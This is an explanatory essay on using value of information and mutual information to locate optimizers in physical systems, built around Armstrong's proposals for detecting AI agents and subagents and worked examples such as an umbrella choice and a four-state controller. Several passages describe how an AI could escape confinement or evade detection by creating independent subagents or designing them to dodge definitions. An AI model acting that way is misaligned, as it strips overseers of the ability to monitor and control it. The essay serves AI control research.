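# Value of information as a criterion for locating optimizers in physical systems

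## What it means to locate an optimizer, and the tools needed

An optimizer is a system that steers some part of the world toward a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points. A thermostat with a heater, for example, brings a room to about 20 degrees whether it starts at 12 or at 17. Animals, firms and some computer programs steer larger parts of the world. Researchers in artificial life, decision theory and AI safety have tried to describe in physical terms what distinguishes optimizers from other systems. One proposal, from AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), is to look for the part of the world that is most valuable to know about or to change.

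The problem behind the proposal is how to tell which part of a system is optimizing, given a complete physical description of the system and the laws that govern how it changes. Nothing in that description is labeled "agent" or "goal".

Locating an optimizer means naming a region of a time slice. A time slice is the full state of the system at one moment, such as everything in a house at noon. A region is any part of that state, connected in space or not, so the thermostat in the hall is a region, and so is the thermostat together with the boiler in the cellar. The horizon is how far ahead of the time slice the predicted future lies. If someone at noon cares about the temperature at midnight, the horizon is twelve hours.

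One way to start locating an optimizer is to look for cohesive entities. The thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) does this in multivariate Markov chains, which are sets of variables whose probabilities at each step depend on the step before. It defines an agent as a distinguished entity that exists within a strictly larger system and exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. To find entities, it looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. This reduces the number of candidates, but cohesion alone doesn't distinguish optimizers from other objects, since a rock is at least as cohesive as a thermostat.

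### Why appearances do not settle it

Textbooks usually draw an agent as a box with an arrow in for observations and an arrow out for actions. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use two characters to show what is wrong with this picture. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the boundary between him and the game is clear. Emmy acts in the real world, where she has no well-defined input and output channels and is made of the same kinds of parts as her surroundings. Every agent in a full physical description is in Emmy's position. Armstrong adds that someone could deliberately hide an agent in the movements of the solar system or the activity of the internet, and that a searcher would have trouble even defining what to look for.

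Even an agent in plain view has no settled boundary. A driver often identifies with the car rather than with her own body. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that may or may not belong to the person, depending on what the person is doing with it. The paper also gives the example of a learning program built on a neural network. One can draw the program's boundary around the whole network plus the random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and quantities as basic as the program's best policy depend on the choice.

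Sometimes the boundary also extends back in time. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if it would adapt to a change in how its actions influence the world. A thermostat alone fails this test, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, since designers who knew of the change would probably have built a different thermostat. This makes it hard to find the agent by searching a single time slice, because the designers may have died years earlier.

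*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) treats identifying an agent as an optimization problem, in which one chooses the boundary and the description of the system's insides together so that they best serve the system's operational goals. But this calculation needs goals, which are hard to pin down because, unlike boundaries, they are too easy to assign. One can say that a rock has the goal of rolling down the hill, or that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20. No observation can refute such claims, because one can always define the goal as whatever the system does. Abel and colleagues point out that even a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour.

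Even a careful definition can admit trivial cases. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start with a set of "good" states of an agent and its environment taken together. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of states that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it receives new sensor input. A doorstop qualifies because it does its job merely by existing, and it can be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They do not offer a measure of how trivial an interpretation is, and most systems of interest lie somewhere between the two.

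Virgo and colleagues list the choices an observer must make before applying any of this mathematics: which system to treat as the agent, where to draw its boundary, what the system is trying to do, and how it is doing it. Abel and colleagues similarly conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. To decide among the possible choices, Virgo and colleagues suggest evaluating them numerically and preferring the ones that score well. Value of information is a candidate for such a score.

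In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposes treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then checking whether the resulting predictions come true. He argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer. The strategy works on people and clams, and Dennett reports an electrician who used it on lightning, but on a rock it adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, starts from a different view, that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". If Dennett is right, usefulness for prediction is a fair guide to where the agents are. If Filan is right, a region could be indispensable for predicting the future and still lack the machinery that makes something an agent, so someone would have to examine its internal workings.

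Another reply to the rock, optimization at a distance, counts only systems that steer things far away from themselves.

### Whether, where and how powerful

Whether a system contains an optimizer, where the optimizer is, and how powerful it is are three separate questions, though people often conflate them. The research group Dovetail distinguishes them in *Defining agents*, where it asks for a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where, along with other measurements of the agent's properties.

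In the earlier example of the heated house, one can test whether something optimizes without looking inside the walls, by opening the windows in January, closing them, and watching the temperature climb back to 20 degrees. But either a thermostat in the hall or a caretaker working the boiler valve in the cellar could produce the same temperature record, so the record doesn't reveal where the optimizer is. The optimizer's power depends on how tightly it holds the temperature and how hard a frost it can withstand, and one can measure both without knowing whether the optimizer is the thermostat or the caretaker.

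In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair proposes that the more specific the target a thing seems to hit, the more agentic its behaviour. Altair separates this from agent structure, which is roughly a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of values. A look-up table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations could behave exactly like a planner without having any of these components. The table would have to be enormous, since the number of rows grows exponentially with time, but its behaviour alone would not distinguish it from a planner.

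Armstrong's criterion mainly addresses where an optimizer is. It ranks regions, so some region will rank highest even in a system that contains no optimizer.

### Uncertainty, information and intervention

To say how much a region matters for predicting the future, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy. For a variable F with possible values f,

H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. A day with a 30% chance of rain has 0.88 bits.

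Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;F) = H(F) − H(F|X),

where H(F|X) is the average uncertainty about F that remains once X is known. A perfect rain forecast would carry all 0.88 bits, and a roll of dice in another town would carry none.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;F|Z) = H(F|Z) − H(F|X,Z), is the information X adds about F for someone who already knows Z. A second thermometer in the same room adds almost nothing to the first. A variable can also be more informative once another is known. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Either switch alone gives 0 bits about the lamp, but it gives a full bit to someone who already knows the position of the other. So one cannot score each small region separately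 and add up the results.

All of these quantities concern observing a variable, which is different from setting it. An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside. Seeing smoke over a building is evidence of a fire, so P(fire | smoke) is high. Running a smoke machine on the roof doesn't make a fire more likely, so P(fire | do(smoke)) is the ordinary chance of a fire. Mutual information cannot capture this difference because it is symmetric, meaning smoke carries as many bits about fire as fire does about smoke.

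### What knowing and controlling are worth

Bits take no account of what is at stake. Decision theory does, by asking how much better someone can choose after learning something. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook treatment, *The Value of Information and Control*, defines the value of information about X for a decision as the extra utility the decision-maker can obtain by knowing X when making it. For a single choice among acts a, that is

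Σ P(x) max E[U(a) | x] − max E[U(a)],

with the sum over the values x and each maximum over the acts: the expected utility of the best choice after learning, minus that of the best choice before.

The running example, with full numbers in *Sequential Decisions*, is whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 100 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Taking it is worth 20 on a dry day and 70 on a wet one. Without further information, leaving it yields 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average and taking it yields 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35, so leaving it is the better choice.

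Suppose a forecast is available, and the chance of rain is 8% after "sunny", 35% after "cloudy" and 72% after "rainy". With these payoffs the umbrella is worth carrying only when the chance of rain exceeds about 53%, so only "rainy" changes the choice. That result comes up a quarter of the time, and on those days taking the umbrella yields 56 instead of 28. Having the forecast is therefore worth a quarter of the 28 gained, or 7, so it is worth buying at a price of 5 but not at 10.

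| What the decision-maker has | Expected utility of the best choice |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 70 |
| The forecast | 77 |
| Certain knowledge of the weather | 91 |
| Control of the weather | 100 |

The forecast carries about 0.24 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about rain, but the number of bits does not determine the value of the information. If someone already knows that the forecast is not "rainy", learning which of the other two it is moves the chance of rain to 8% or to 35%. This information has no value here because the umbrella stays at home either way. In general, information has zero value when the best choice is the same whatever one learns.

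The last row of the table shows the value of control, the amount the decision-maker gains by setting a variable instead of leaving it to chance. A decision-maker who could stop the rain would leave the umbrella behind and collect 100 every day, 9 more than with perfect knowledge.

However, controlling a variable is not always worth more than knowing its value. Poole and Mackworth's other example is a person who may hear a report of people leaving a building and must decide whether to call the fire department. Calling lowers utility by 200, checking for smoke lowers it by 20, and failing to call during a fire lowers it by 5,000. The best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the person can instead make or prevent smoke at will, without seeing whether there is a fire, the expected utility drops to −23.2, because smoke that the person controls is no longer a sign of fire. Smoke in this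 example is therefore worth knowing about but not worth controlling. Armstrong's phrase "know about" or "change" covers two quantities, which can point to different regions.

Free information never has negative value for an ideal decision-maker acting alone. I. J. Good gave the well-known proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had sketched the result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another early version to a paper Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof compares someone who must pick one act before learning the result with someone who learns it first and can pick the best act for each possible result. The second person's expected payoff is the average of the maximum payoffs, which is never less than the maximum of the average payoffs, because they can always ignore the information and pick the same act as the first.

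The theorem's conditions matter more than its proof, and Skyrms makes several of them explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The decision-maker must be certain of updating correctly on the news and then choosing the best act, and finding out must not disturb the thing in question. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz adds the reader who spoils a crime novel by looking up the villain before deciding whether to read it. Another of his cases shows why the decision-maker must also be the only agent involved. A reliable predictor has put money in two boxes, and put in less if she expected the chooser to look out of the window for rain. Under causal decision theory, where an act's value depends on what it brings about, the chooser does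 better not to look.

Real observers run into such trouble all the time, but a hypothetical observer avoids it if they can read a region's state without affecting it and nobody inside the system can anticipate the reading.

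## The proposal: the part of the world most worth knowing or changing

Armstrong's criterion relies on a hypothetical observer of this kind. He posted *Detecting agents and subagents* on 10 March 2015 as part of a series of ideas for controlling AI. In his index to the series, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, he says the common theme is that anyone who wants an AI to have some property must define it and then code it, because the AI won't have it by default. Many proposals for controlling AI need a definition of an agent. For instance, an AI limited to a fixed amount of computing time could build a second AI without the limit, and a rule against doing so has to specify what counts as a second AI.

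### Low impact in reverse

The criterion reverses an earlier idea about how to build an AI that changes little. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give an AI the utility u − μR, where u rewards a modest task such as filtering spam, R penalizes effects on the rest of the world, and μ sets the weight of that penalty. One of their suggestions for R is to measure how much someone would learn about the future by finding out whether the AI had been switched on. If the AI has a low impact, this fact should not be unusually informative compared with other facts about the world.

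Unlike that test, which starts with a known AI and checks that it is unimportant, Armstrong's criterion starts with the whole world and looks for whatever is most important. He takes a time slice around the moment when a superintelligent agent has just been turned on, and asks which piece of information in it would be most relevant to predicting the future. He answers that it is obviously the agent. If a laboratory had just started a program that would turn the asteroids into machinery, a forecaster who knew every ocean current but had never heard of the program would get the next century badly wrong.

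So Armstrong defines the agent as the part of the slice that is most valuable to know about, or that would be most valuable to change if we could change it. He calls this value "importance".

A similar idea came up in an earlier forum discussion, *New paper from MIRI*, about a decision theory paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter asked how to tell from past events whether a decision-making agent had been at work. Another replied that looking for improbable results would be circular, because you must already be able to recognise agents to know what is improbable without one. This commenter could only suggest looking for a small part of the environment that shapes a large part, a "determining nexus". Armstrong's proposal adds a way to decide which part is the nexus.

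### Messages, bit flips and bombs

A region can only be valuable to someone, so the criterion needs a judge, a hypothetical agent whose preferences determine what is worth knowing or changing. In Armstrong's first procedure, the judge receives every detail of the time slice but cannot act on it. It can only send a message of limited length to a copy of itself that can act. The message therefore contains what the judge considers most worth knowing. Armstrong expects that it would almost certainly mention any enemy agent.

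The procedure needs a limit on how much the judge can send, because otherwise the judge would send the whole slice. If the judge can send only a couple of sentences, the address of a data centre that houses a hostile AI is worth far more than the positions of a few air molecules.

A short message doesn't have to describe a region, though. The judge and its copy think alike, so the judge could work out the best plan and send only "carry out plan 7". That might be the most useful message possible, but it wouldn't locate anything. Restricting the judge to reporting the states of regions would prevent this. But it might then report a large, unguarded deposit of uranium, and no rule about the form of the message would prevent that, because the deposit is worth knowing about.

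In the second procedure, the judge may change some of the data instead. Armstrong describes this as flipping real-world bits, at least conceptually, and seeing which ones the judge prefers to flip. A real-world bit could be whether a particular memory cell holds a charge. Flipping a few of the right bits might reverse an AI's goal and turn an enemy into an ally. The number of flips has to be small here too, because with enough of them the judge might do best to write a copy of itself into an empty supercomputer. The procedure would then pick out that supercomputer, even though nothing had been running on it.

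The two procedures can disagree, as in the fire example, where smoke was worth knowing about but not worth controlling. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the opposite case. The signal that activates their AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. In a slice taken while the signal is on its way, the state of the gas is hardly worth learning for a judge that already knows about the AI, since the signal almost always gets through. But if the AI would be a dangerous rival, being able to change the gas and block the signal is worth a great deal.

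Armstrong also considers letting the judge plant hypothetical bombs across the world, if someone can define counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different) well enough. He thinks the judge would probably use each bomb to eliminate a rival. Bombs have two advantages over messages. A message might report a resource the judge wants, such as a uranium deposit, but the judge has no reason to blow it up. The judge also has to put each bomb somewhere, so its choice always gives a location.

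All three versions have trouble with chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. A capricious voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because he got apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, because many minor effects could have swung such an election, so they look for changes that someone could have predicted in advance. A judge that sees the whole slice and can calculate its consequences exactly isn't limited to predictable changes, so it might decide that the contents of a kitchen cupboard are the most important thing in the country. Armstrong suggests that adding noise could improve his definition, and it should help here, because a little randomness would swamp the effect of the apricots, while a capable agent would probably still reach its goal.

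### Why the judge gathers resources

Armstrong chooses as the judge a pure resource gatherer, an agent that wants means such as energy, matter and power without yet wanting them for anything in particular. A judge with ordinary tastes would give answers that reflect those tastes. A stamp collector, for example, would want to hear about post offices. Almost every other agent is an enemy of the resource gatherer, because it uses up resources the gatherer could have had.

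Armstrong explains how to build such an agent in a companion post from the same day, *Resource gathering and precorriged agents*. Let v be some quantity, such as the number of paperclips in the world. The judge's utility is Xv, where X is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The judge will learn X later by observing something it cannot affect, such as a distant galaxy.

For now the judge has no reason to make paperclips, because ten more of them are worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 to it on average. But a machine that will be able to make or destroy ten paperclips once X is known is worth 10 to it today. The judge will make ten if X turns out to be +1 and destroy ten if X is −1, gaining 10 either way. The same reasoning applies to anything that will help the judge raise or lower v, so it accumulates power while it waits to learn X.

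However, the choice of v still affects what the judge wants. Armstrong imagines an official who heads a committee that decides how many paperclips the world should have. The judge would be desperate for this job but wouldn't care much about the equivalent job for staples. A detector based on this judge would identify the paperclip committee.

Armstrong's remedy makes the judge uncertain among many utility functions, with each function u as probable as its opposite −u. These functions average to zero, so the judge has no current motivation. It still gathers resources, because it will eventually have a goal and need the means to pursue it.

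One objection is that nobody can be completely ignorant of their own utility function in the way this seems to require. Complete ignorance would presumably mean giving every possible function the same weight, but equal weights on infinitely many functions cannot add up to 1. Statisticians call weights that don't have a finite total an improper prior. A judge with a proper prior can average over its possible utilities and choose the best act, but that choice will depend on the prior.

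Making u and −u equally probable doesn't solve this. The judge then has no preference between more paperclips and fewer, but if it puts 90% of its probability on functions about paperclips, it will still care about the paperclip committee. Armstrong recognises the problem, giving the example of a bad prior made of many tiny variations on a single function, and suggests giving more weight to simpler functions. Favouring simpler functions penalises one that counts paperclips and staples together, but he argues that this hardly matters, since the simpler functions already make the judge want power over both.

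The scale of the functions also matters. The functions u and 1,000u rank outcomes in the same order, but 1,000u counts a thousand times as much in an average. Someone therefore has to choose the scales as well as the probabilities, and no fact about the physical system determines either.

How much this weakens the proposal depends on what one is looking for. An AI that is about to seize most of the matter and energy in the solar system threatens paperclips, staples and nearly everything else, so judges with very different priors would all rank it first. For a town council or a thermostat, the ranking could change with the prior. It could also change with the strength of the judge's active copy, which Armstrong doesn't specify, because an armed guard who is an important rival to a weak copy would be a negligible one to a superintelligence. Armstrong considered the definition underspecified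 rather than easy to hack, and thought this was a good starting point.

By September 2015 he doubted that importance had one correct scale. In *Agents detecting agents* he calls a universal measure "moderately unlikely" and instead checks importance for every utility function in a broad class. The class has to exclude some functions, such as that of a judge who wants staples when a certain AI is on and paperclips when it is off. The AI is important to that judge by definition, however little it does.

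### Following importance through time

Armstrong also imagines moving the time slice forward from the past to track where importance lies. Years before a superintelligent AI exists, the facts that bear on its creation are scattered among programmers, investors and chip factories. As its creation approaches, importance concentrates around the preparations. Importance is most concentrated when the AI is created or, if its makers had confined it, when it escapes. Armstrong thinks it is hard for an AI to have a large impact without being detected, because the moment of its creation is so informative.

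The same method might reveal a subagent, which is an agent made by another agent. Suppose an AI in a Dublin data centre designs a controller for a factory in Osaka, and the data centre's owners then delete the AI. Dublin suddenly becomes less important and Osaka more important. Armstrong says a sudden drop in an agent's importance could mean that the agent has failed or that it has created a subagent. A simultaneous jump in importance at another location suggests a subagent.

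A jump in importance from one agent to another does not prove that the second is a subagent of the first. When a president loses an election, importance passes to the winner within a few months, but the winner is not the loser's subagent. We would need to know how the two are related, and Armstrong offers several ways to find out.

The first comparison uses the overlap between facts. A powerful subagent is strong evidence that a powerful agent existed earlier, so learning about both should be worth less than the separate values of learning about each would suggest. In another comparison, the judge considers the original agent together with its subagent, then the same pair after a "thermodynamic miracle", an absurdly unlikely physical accident, has reversed what the subagent wants. Armstrong also suggests comparing a subagent that emerged from natural processes with one that emerged from such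 a miracle, to see how its importance changes.

The value of change can also show whether the first agent is still in control. If the Osaka controller takes orders from Dublin, changing the Dublin AI's goal changes what happens in both places, so that change is very valuable to the judge. If the controller has become independent, changing Dublin's goal achieves much less. Measuring only how well each site predicts the future could miss this difference.

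An agent might try to avoid being found by creating many independent subagents. To detect this, Armstrong would look for importance that was once concentrated and then dispersed.

### Powerful things and influential decisions

One commenter told Armstrong that his definition was "really a definition of powerful things", adding that this was extremely relevant. Armstrong had already partly answered this in the post, where he concedes that the definition doesn't exactly identify agents but says that anything else it picks out must also be very important.

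This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find dangers. Someone who searches for a hostile AI and finds an asteroid heading for Earth has not wasted their time. But it is weak if the aim is to locate optimizers, because it covers only what the criterion picks out by mistake, not the optimizers it misses. For example, the thermostat in the heated house holds the room at 20 degrees all winter, but no resource gatherer would use any of its message on it.

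The commenter who suggested looking for a determining nexus had seen this problem. That method works only if the agent is powerful enough to affect its surroundings and wants them to be different. An agent that likes the world as it is may do nothing, leaving nothing to detect. The commenter called the method a "low-sensitivity screening-test" and suggested disturbing the environment to see whether some small part of it restored the rest to its previous state. Armstrong's criterion can also miss such agents. He says that a good satisficer, an agent that stops at a good enough outcome instead of pursuing the best one, should never register as a powerful agent, and that this could serve as a definition of a satisficer. Since a satisficer is still an agent, the criterion must measure power rather than agency.

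Armstrong came close to saying so himself six months later. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (September 2015), he writes that his attempt to detect subagents "more properly detects influential decisions", which could include the decision to create a subagent. By then he thought it almost impossible to define a subagent. He wonders whether a corporation is one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. The best definition he had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan, such as one that would divert an approaching meteor. But he expected an AI to get around this by programming its subagents not to be "reactive" in whatever way the definition required.

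The change from agents to decisions matters because a decision is an event, and the place where it happens may contain an optimizer only briefly, or not at all. While the signal is passing through Armstrong and Levinstein's gas, the state of the gas determines whether the AI will run. A judge who can flip a few bits might well flip them there, although the gas optimizes nothing. A moment earlier, the judge might have chosen bits in the engineer's finger at the switch.

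*Agents detecting agents*, from the same day in September, accepts that the method measures influence. Armstrong imagines an expansionist agent that spreads through all the space it can reach and fills it with tracking devices and other things. If another agent is hiding there, the expansionist will eventually find it or run into trouble from it, unless the hidden agent retreats so far that it has no visible effect on the expansionist's plans. Armstrong concludes that if the expansionist finds the hidden agent unimportant, that agent is almost certainly unimportant. Nobody has to build the expansionist, since the argument requires only an estimate of what it would find. The argument is fairly convincing about influence, but it leaves open whether a hidden agent exists.

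*Tackling the subagent problem* (January 2016) describes Armstrong's importance methods as a way to ensure that subagents have little influence, though they may exist. Armstrong adds that the formal definition of importance still has to match the informal idea. He then tries to define subagents by how they process information. In his example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the others forever. Someone will announce the right door just after Clippy goes to sleep, so Clippy programs a robot to fetch the paperclip. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that acts on the announcement succeeds every time. Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to shoot at the right spot, and an unarmed one has to bargain with the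 guard or trick him. Each method needs a different amount of information processing, so adding more guards, or more competent ones, would help to grade the robot's abilities more finely. Armstrong thought this approach would probably fail too "without something more", but it examines how a system turns information into results, which measuring a region's importance doesn't show.

Even with these concessions, the criterion is useful as a screen. If an optimizer is strong enough to take most of a world's resources, nearly any resource-gathering judge should rank its region at or near the top once the optimizer is running. A region that a wide range of judges rank low may still contain an optimizer, but probably not one that will much affect what those judges care about within the horizon. Someone still has to find out whether the top-ranked regions steer the future or merely have large effects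 on it.

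## Turning importance into a number

Armstrong's procedures show which region a judge would report or change first, but not how far ahead of the next region it is. Two fairly simple scores can put a number on this. The judge's score is how much a fact changes the judge's expected utility, and the predictor's score is how many bits of information a region gives about the future. Both can be calculated by hand in a small enough world, where they can rank the same regions in opposite orders.

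### The judge's score

Because Armstrong doubted that importance has a single universal scale, the score he proposed in September 2015 depends on a utility function v. For a fact W, such as "this AI has been switched on", the score is

|E(v | W) − E(v | not W)|,

which is the gap between the utility expected if W is true and the utility expected if it is false. If a judge that collects iron expects 50 tonnes when a rival's factory is running and 80 when it isn't, the running factory scores 30. Armstrong leaves the estimates to an idealised agent with immense computing power, which exists only in the definition.

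Armstrong combines the scores for his broad class of utilities by taking their maximum or a "softmax", a smoothed maximum that lower scores also affect. With the maximum, a fact counts as unimportant only if it makes little difference to every utility v in the class.

Armstrong calls the result "uncalibrated", since a score of 30 means nothing by itself. He suggests comparing it with the scores of other events, such as the creation of an expansionist AI or the death of a particular human being. An AI that is supposed to have little influence should score far below the expansionist AI and perhaps no higher than one person's death.

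### Four states and a volcano

The predictor's score is the mutual information I(X;F) between the state of a region X in the time slice and the future F at the chosen horizon, so it doesn't require a judge.

Consider an invented world, the four-state example, in which some matter is always in one of four states, numbered 0 to 3. One can picture a turntable that faces north, east, south or west. Its present state is E. A controller holds a goal G in its memory, which is also one of the four states. G and E are independent, and each is equally likely to take any of its four values. The controller reads both and turns the matter by

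A = G − E (mod 4),

where "mod 4" means that the count returns to 0 after 3, as it does with quarter turns. The future state is therefore

F = E + A = G (mod 4).

If the table faces west (3) and the goal is east (1), the controller makes two quarter turns and the table ends up facing east.

A nearby volcano, V, will erupt with probability 0.01. If it erupts, it will destroy everything, whatever the controller does. The state of the magma in the time slice already determines whether V will erupt.

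The uncertainty about F has two parts. Whether there will be ash accounts for 0.081 bits. In the other 99% of cases the future is one of four equally likely states, which is 2 bits. So H(F) = 0.081 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.061 bits. Someone who learns G is unsure only about the eruption, which gives

I(G;F) = 2.061 − 0.081 = 1.98 bits.

Someone who learns V still can't tell which of the four states to expect if there is no eruption, so 1.98 bits of uncertainty remain and I(V;F) = 0.081. The controller cancels whatever state the matter started in, so learning E doesn't help and I(E;F) = 0.

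We can compare this with the judge's score using two example judges. One gets 10 from any future except ash, and 0 from ash. The other gets 10 only if the future is state 2.

| Region | Bits about the future | Fact the judges consider | Score for the judge that dislikes ash | Score for the judge that wants state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1.98 | G is 2 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Matter | 0 | E is 2 | 0 | 0 |
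| Volcano | 0.081 | V will erupt | 10 | 2.5 |

The goal doesn't matter to the judge that dislikes ash, because all four goals lead to futures it likes equally. Only the volcano matters to this judge, though the volcano carries about a twenty-fifth as many bits as the goal.

The volcano still ranks above the goal after taking the maximum over many utilities. If the class contains every utility function of the future with values from 0 to 10, the volcano scores 10 and the goal 9.9. For this class, the maximum is 10 times the total variation distance, which is the share of probability one would have to move to turn the forecast given W into the forecast given not W. An eruption moves all of the probability, and learning that the goal is state 2 moves all of it except the 1% chance of ash.

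This calculation ignores how likely W is. The volcano would score 10 even if the chance of an eruption were one in a billion, whereas its score in bits would fall to about 0.00000003. Someone looking for threats may prefer to ignore the probability, but someone who wants to predict what will happen would want to include it.

Both numbers differ from the value of information in decision theory, which is zero unless the information could change a choice. Suppose the judge that dislikes ash can move its property out of the volcano's reach at a cost of 1, which guarantees it 9. It stays, because staying is worth 9.9 on average. If it knew in advance whether the volcano would erupt, it would move only when necessary and average 9.99. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.09, although the eruption has a judge's score of 10. If moving were impossible, the knowledge would be worth nothing, but the judge's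 score would still be 10. Armstrong's formula measures how much is at stake in a fact, which can be far more than anyone gains by learning it.

The more serious difficulty for locating optimizers appears when one removes the controller. Nothing turns the matter any more, so F = E unless the volcano erupts. The matter now scores 1.98 bits, the same as the goal scored before, and the goal scores 0. The score alone doesn't show which world contains an optimizer and which contains a turntable that nobody is turning. Intervening on E would distinguish them, because the controller would cancel the change and the unattended turntable would not.

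The controller's machinery scores 0 in the original world because the forecaster already knew how it works. All the credit goes to the goal, which is the only part of the optimizer the forecaster didn't know.

### What the score depends on

A predictor's score depends on what the forecaster already knows. Someone who knows G gains nothing by reading it again, so its score drops to 0 and the volcano, still at 0.081 bits, ranks first. An AI would also score 0 for a team that had studied it enough to predict everything it would do.

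The scores also depend on the probabilities. If the volcano erupts with probability p, the goal scores 2(1 − p) bits and the volcano scores the entropy of the eruption. At p = 0.5, both score 1 bit. At p = 0.7, the volcano scores 0.88 bits and the goal scores 0.6, although the controller is just as competent.

Suppose the forecaster gives the controller an even chance of being connected. Learning only whether it is connected is worth 0 bits, because the four states are equally likely with or without the controller and the forecast stays the same. The judge's score is also 0 for every utility that depends only on the future state. Learning the goal alone is now worth 0.45 bits, and learning both the goal and whether the controller is connected is worth 0.99. Here, learning that an optimizer exists is valuable only to a forecaster who knows its goal. Armstrong assumed that the most valuable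 thing to learn would be that a superintelligence had just been turned on. His case is different because almost any goal the superintelligence might have would produce a future unlike the one expected without it.

Changing the horizon can also change the ranking of the regions. Suppose the chance of an eruption is 1% a year and the present state of the magma determines the year it happens. At a horizon of one year, the scores are those in the table. At 69 years, the chance that an eruption has turned everything to ash reaches one half, and the goal and the volcano have equal scores. At 200 years, the goal scores 0.27 bits and the volcano 0.57.

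A longer horizon can also separate a goal from inert matter. Suppose there is no volcano, but in every step there is a 50% chance that something knocks the turntable into a random position. Without a controller, the table's present position gives 0.45 bits of information about its position one step ahead, 0.12 bits two steps ahead and 0.03 bits three steps ahead. With a controller that corrects the table after every knock, the goal gives 2 bits at all of these horizons. A longer horizon helps only if the matter is subject to knocks. A planet's position, for example, remains informative for a very long time with nobody steering it.

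The forecaster also has to decide how finely to describe the future. If the description records only whether there is ash, the goal scores 0 and the volcano scores 0.081. If it records whether the outcome is ash, an even state or an odd state, the goal scores 0.99. Describing the ash in more detail raises the volcano's score. Suppose the state of the magma also determines the shape of the ash cloud, and the description includes n independent yes-or-no facts about that shape, each as likely to be true as false. The volcano's score then rises by 0.01 × n bits and matches the goal's at about n = 190. A full physical description of an ash cloud would contain far more facts than that, so a forecaster who insisted on predicting every grain would rank the volcano above the controller's goal, even though the volcano will probably never erupt.

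This is awkward for a criterion meant to work on a bare physical description. Only the full description can be used without someone choosing what matters, and using it assigns most of the importance to whatever determines the most detail.

The remaining choice is how to handle region size. Adding a part to a region never lowers its score, since a forecaster can always ignore the extra part. The whole time slice therefore always has the highest score, here 2.061 bits, so choosing the highest-scoring region doesn't locate an optimizer. Armstrong's limit on how much the judge can pass to its copy in *Detecting agents and subagents* is one way to prevent this. Another is to divide the score by the size of the region, but the ranking can depend on how size is measured. The goal has four possible values and so can hold 2 bits, while the volcano has two and can hold 1. Per bit of capacity, the goal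 scores 0.99 and the volcano 0.081. But the volcano is almost certainly quiet, so its state has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, all of which is information about the future. Per bit of entropy, the volcano scores 1 and the goal 0.99.

### Searching for the best region

Even with these choices settled, there are too many regions to score one by one. A time slice with 100 parts has 75,287,520 regions made of five parts. Engineers who place sensors have the same problem, and their usual shortcut is greedy search. It starts with the most informative single part, then repeatedly adds the part that contributes the most information beyond those already chosen, until the region reaches the size limit. Choosing five parts out of 100 this way takes 490 calculations.

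*Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) studies how to place a few thermometers so that their readings best predict the temperature everywhere else in a building, using data from 54 sensors in a laboratory in Berkeley. An older method puts each new sensor where the temperature is most uncertain given the sensors already in place. This pushes the sensors to the edges of the building, where part of what they could measure is outside the area of interest. Krause and colleagues instead choose places by mutual information, which favours those whose temperature is hard to predict from the sensors chosen so far but easy to predict from the other places without sensors. These places tend to be central. The same distinction matters in a search for optimizers, because a box of random noise is maximally uncertain but observing it usually doesn't help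 predict anything else.

They prove that finding the best set of places is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But greedy search did well when they chose up to five places out of 16, few enough to find the true optimum for comparison. The greedy choice was never more than 5% worse than the optimum.

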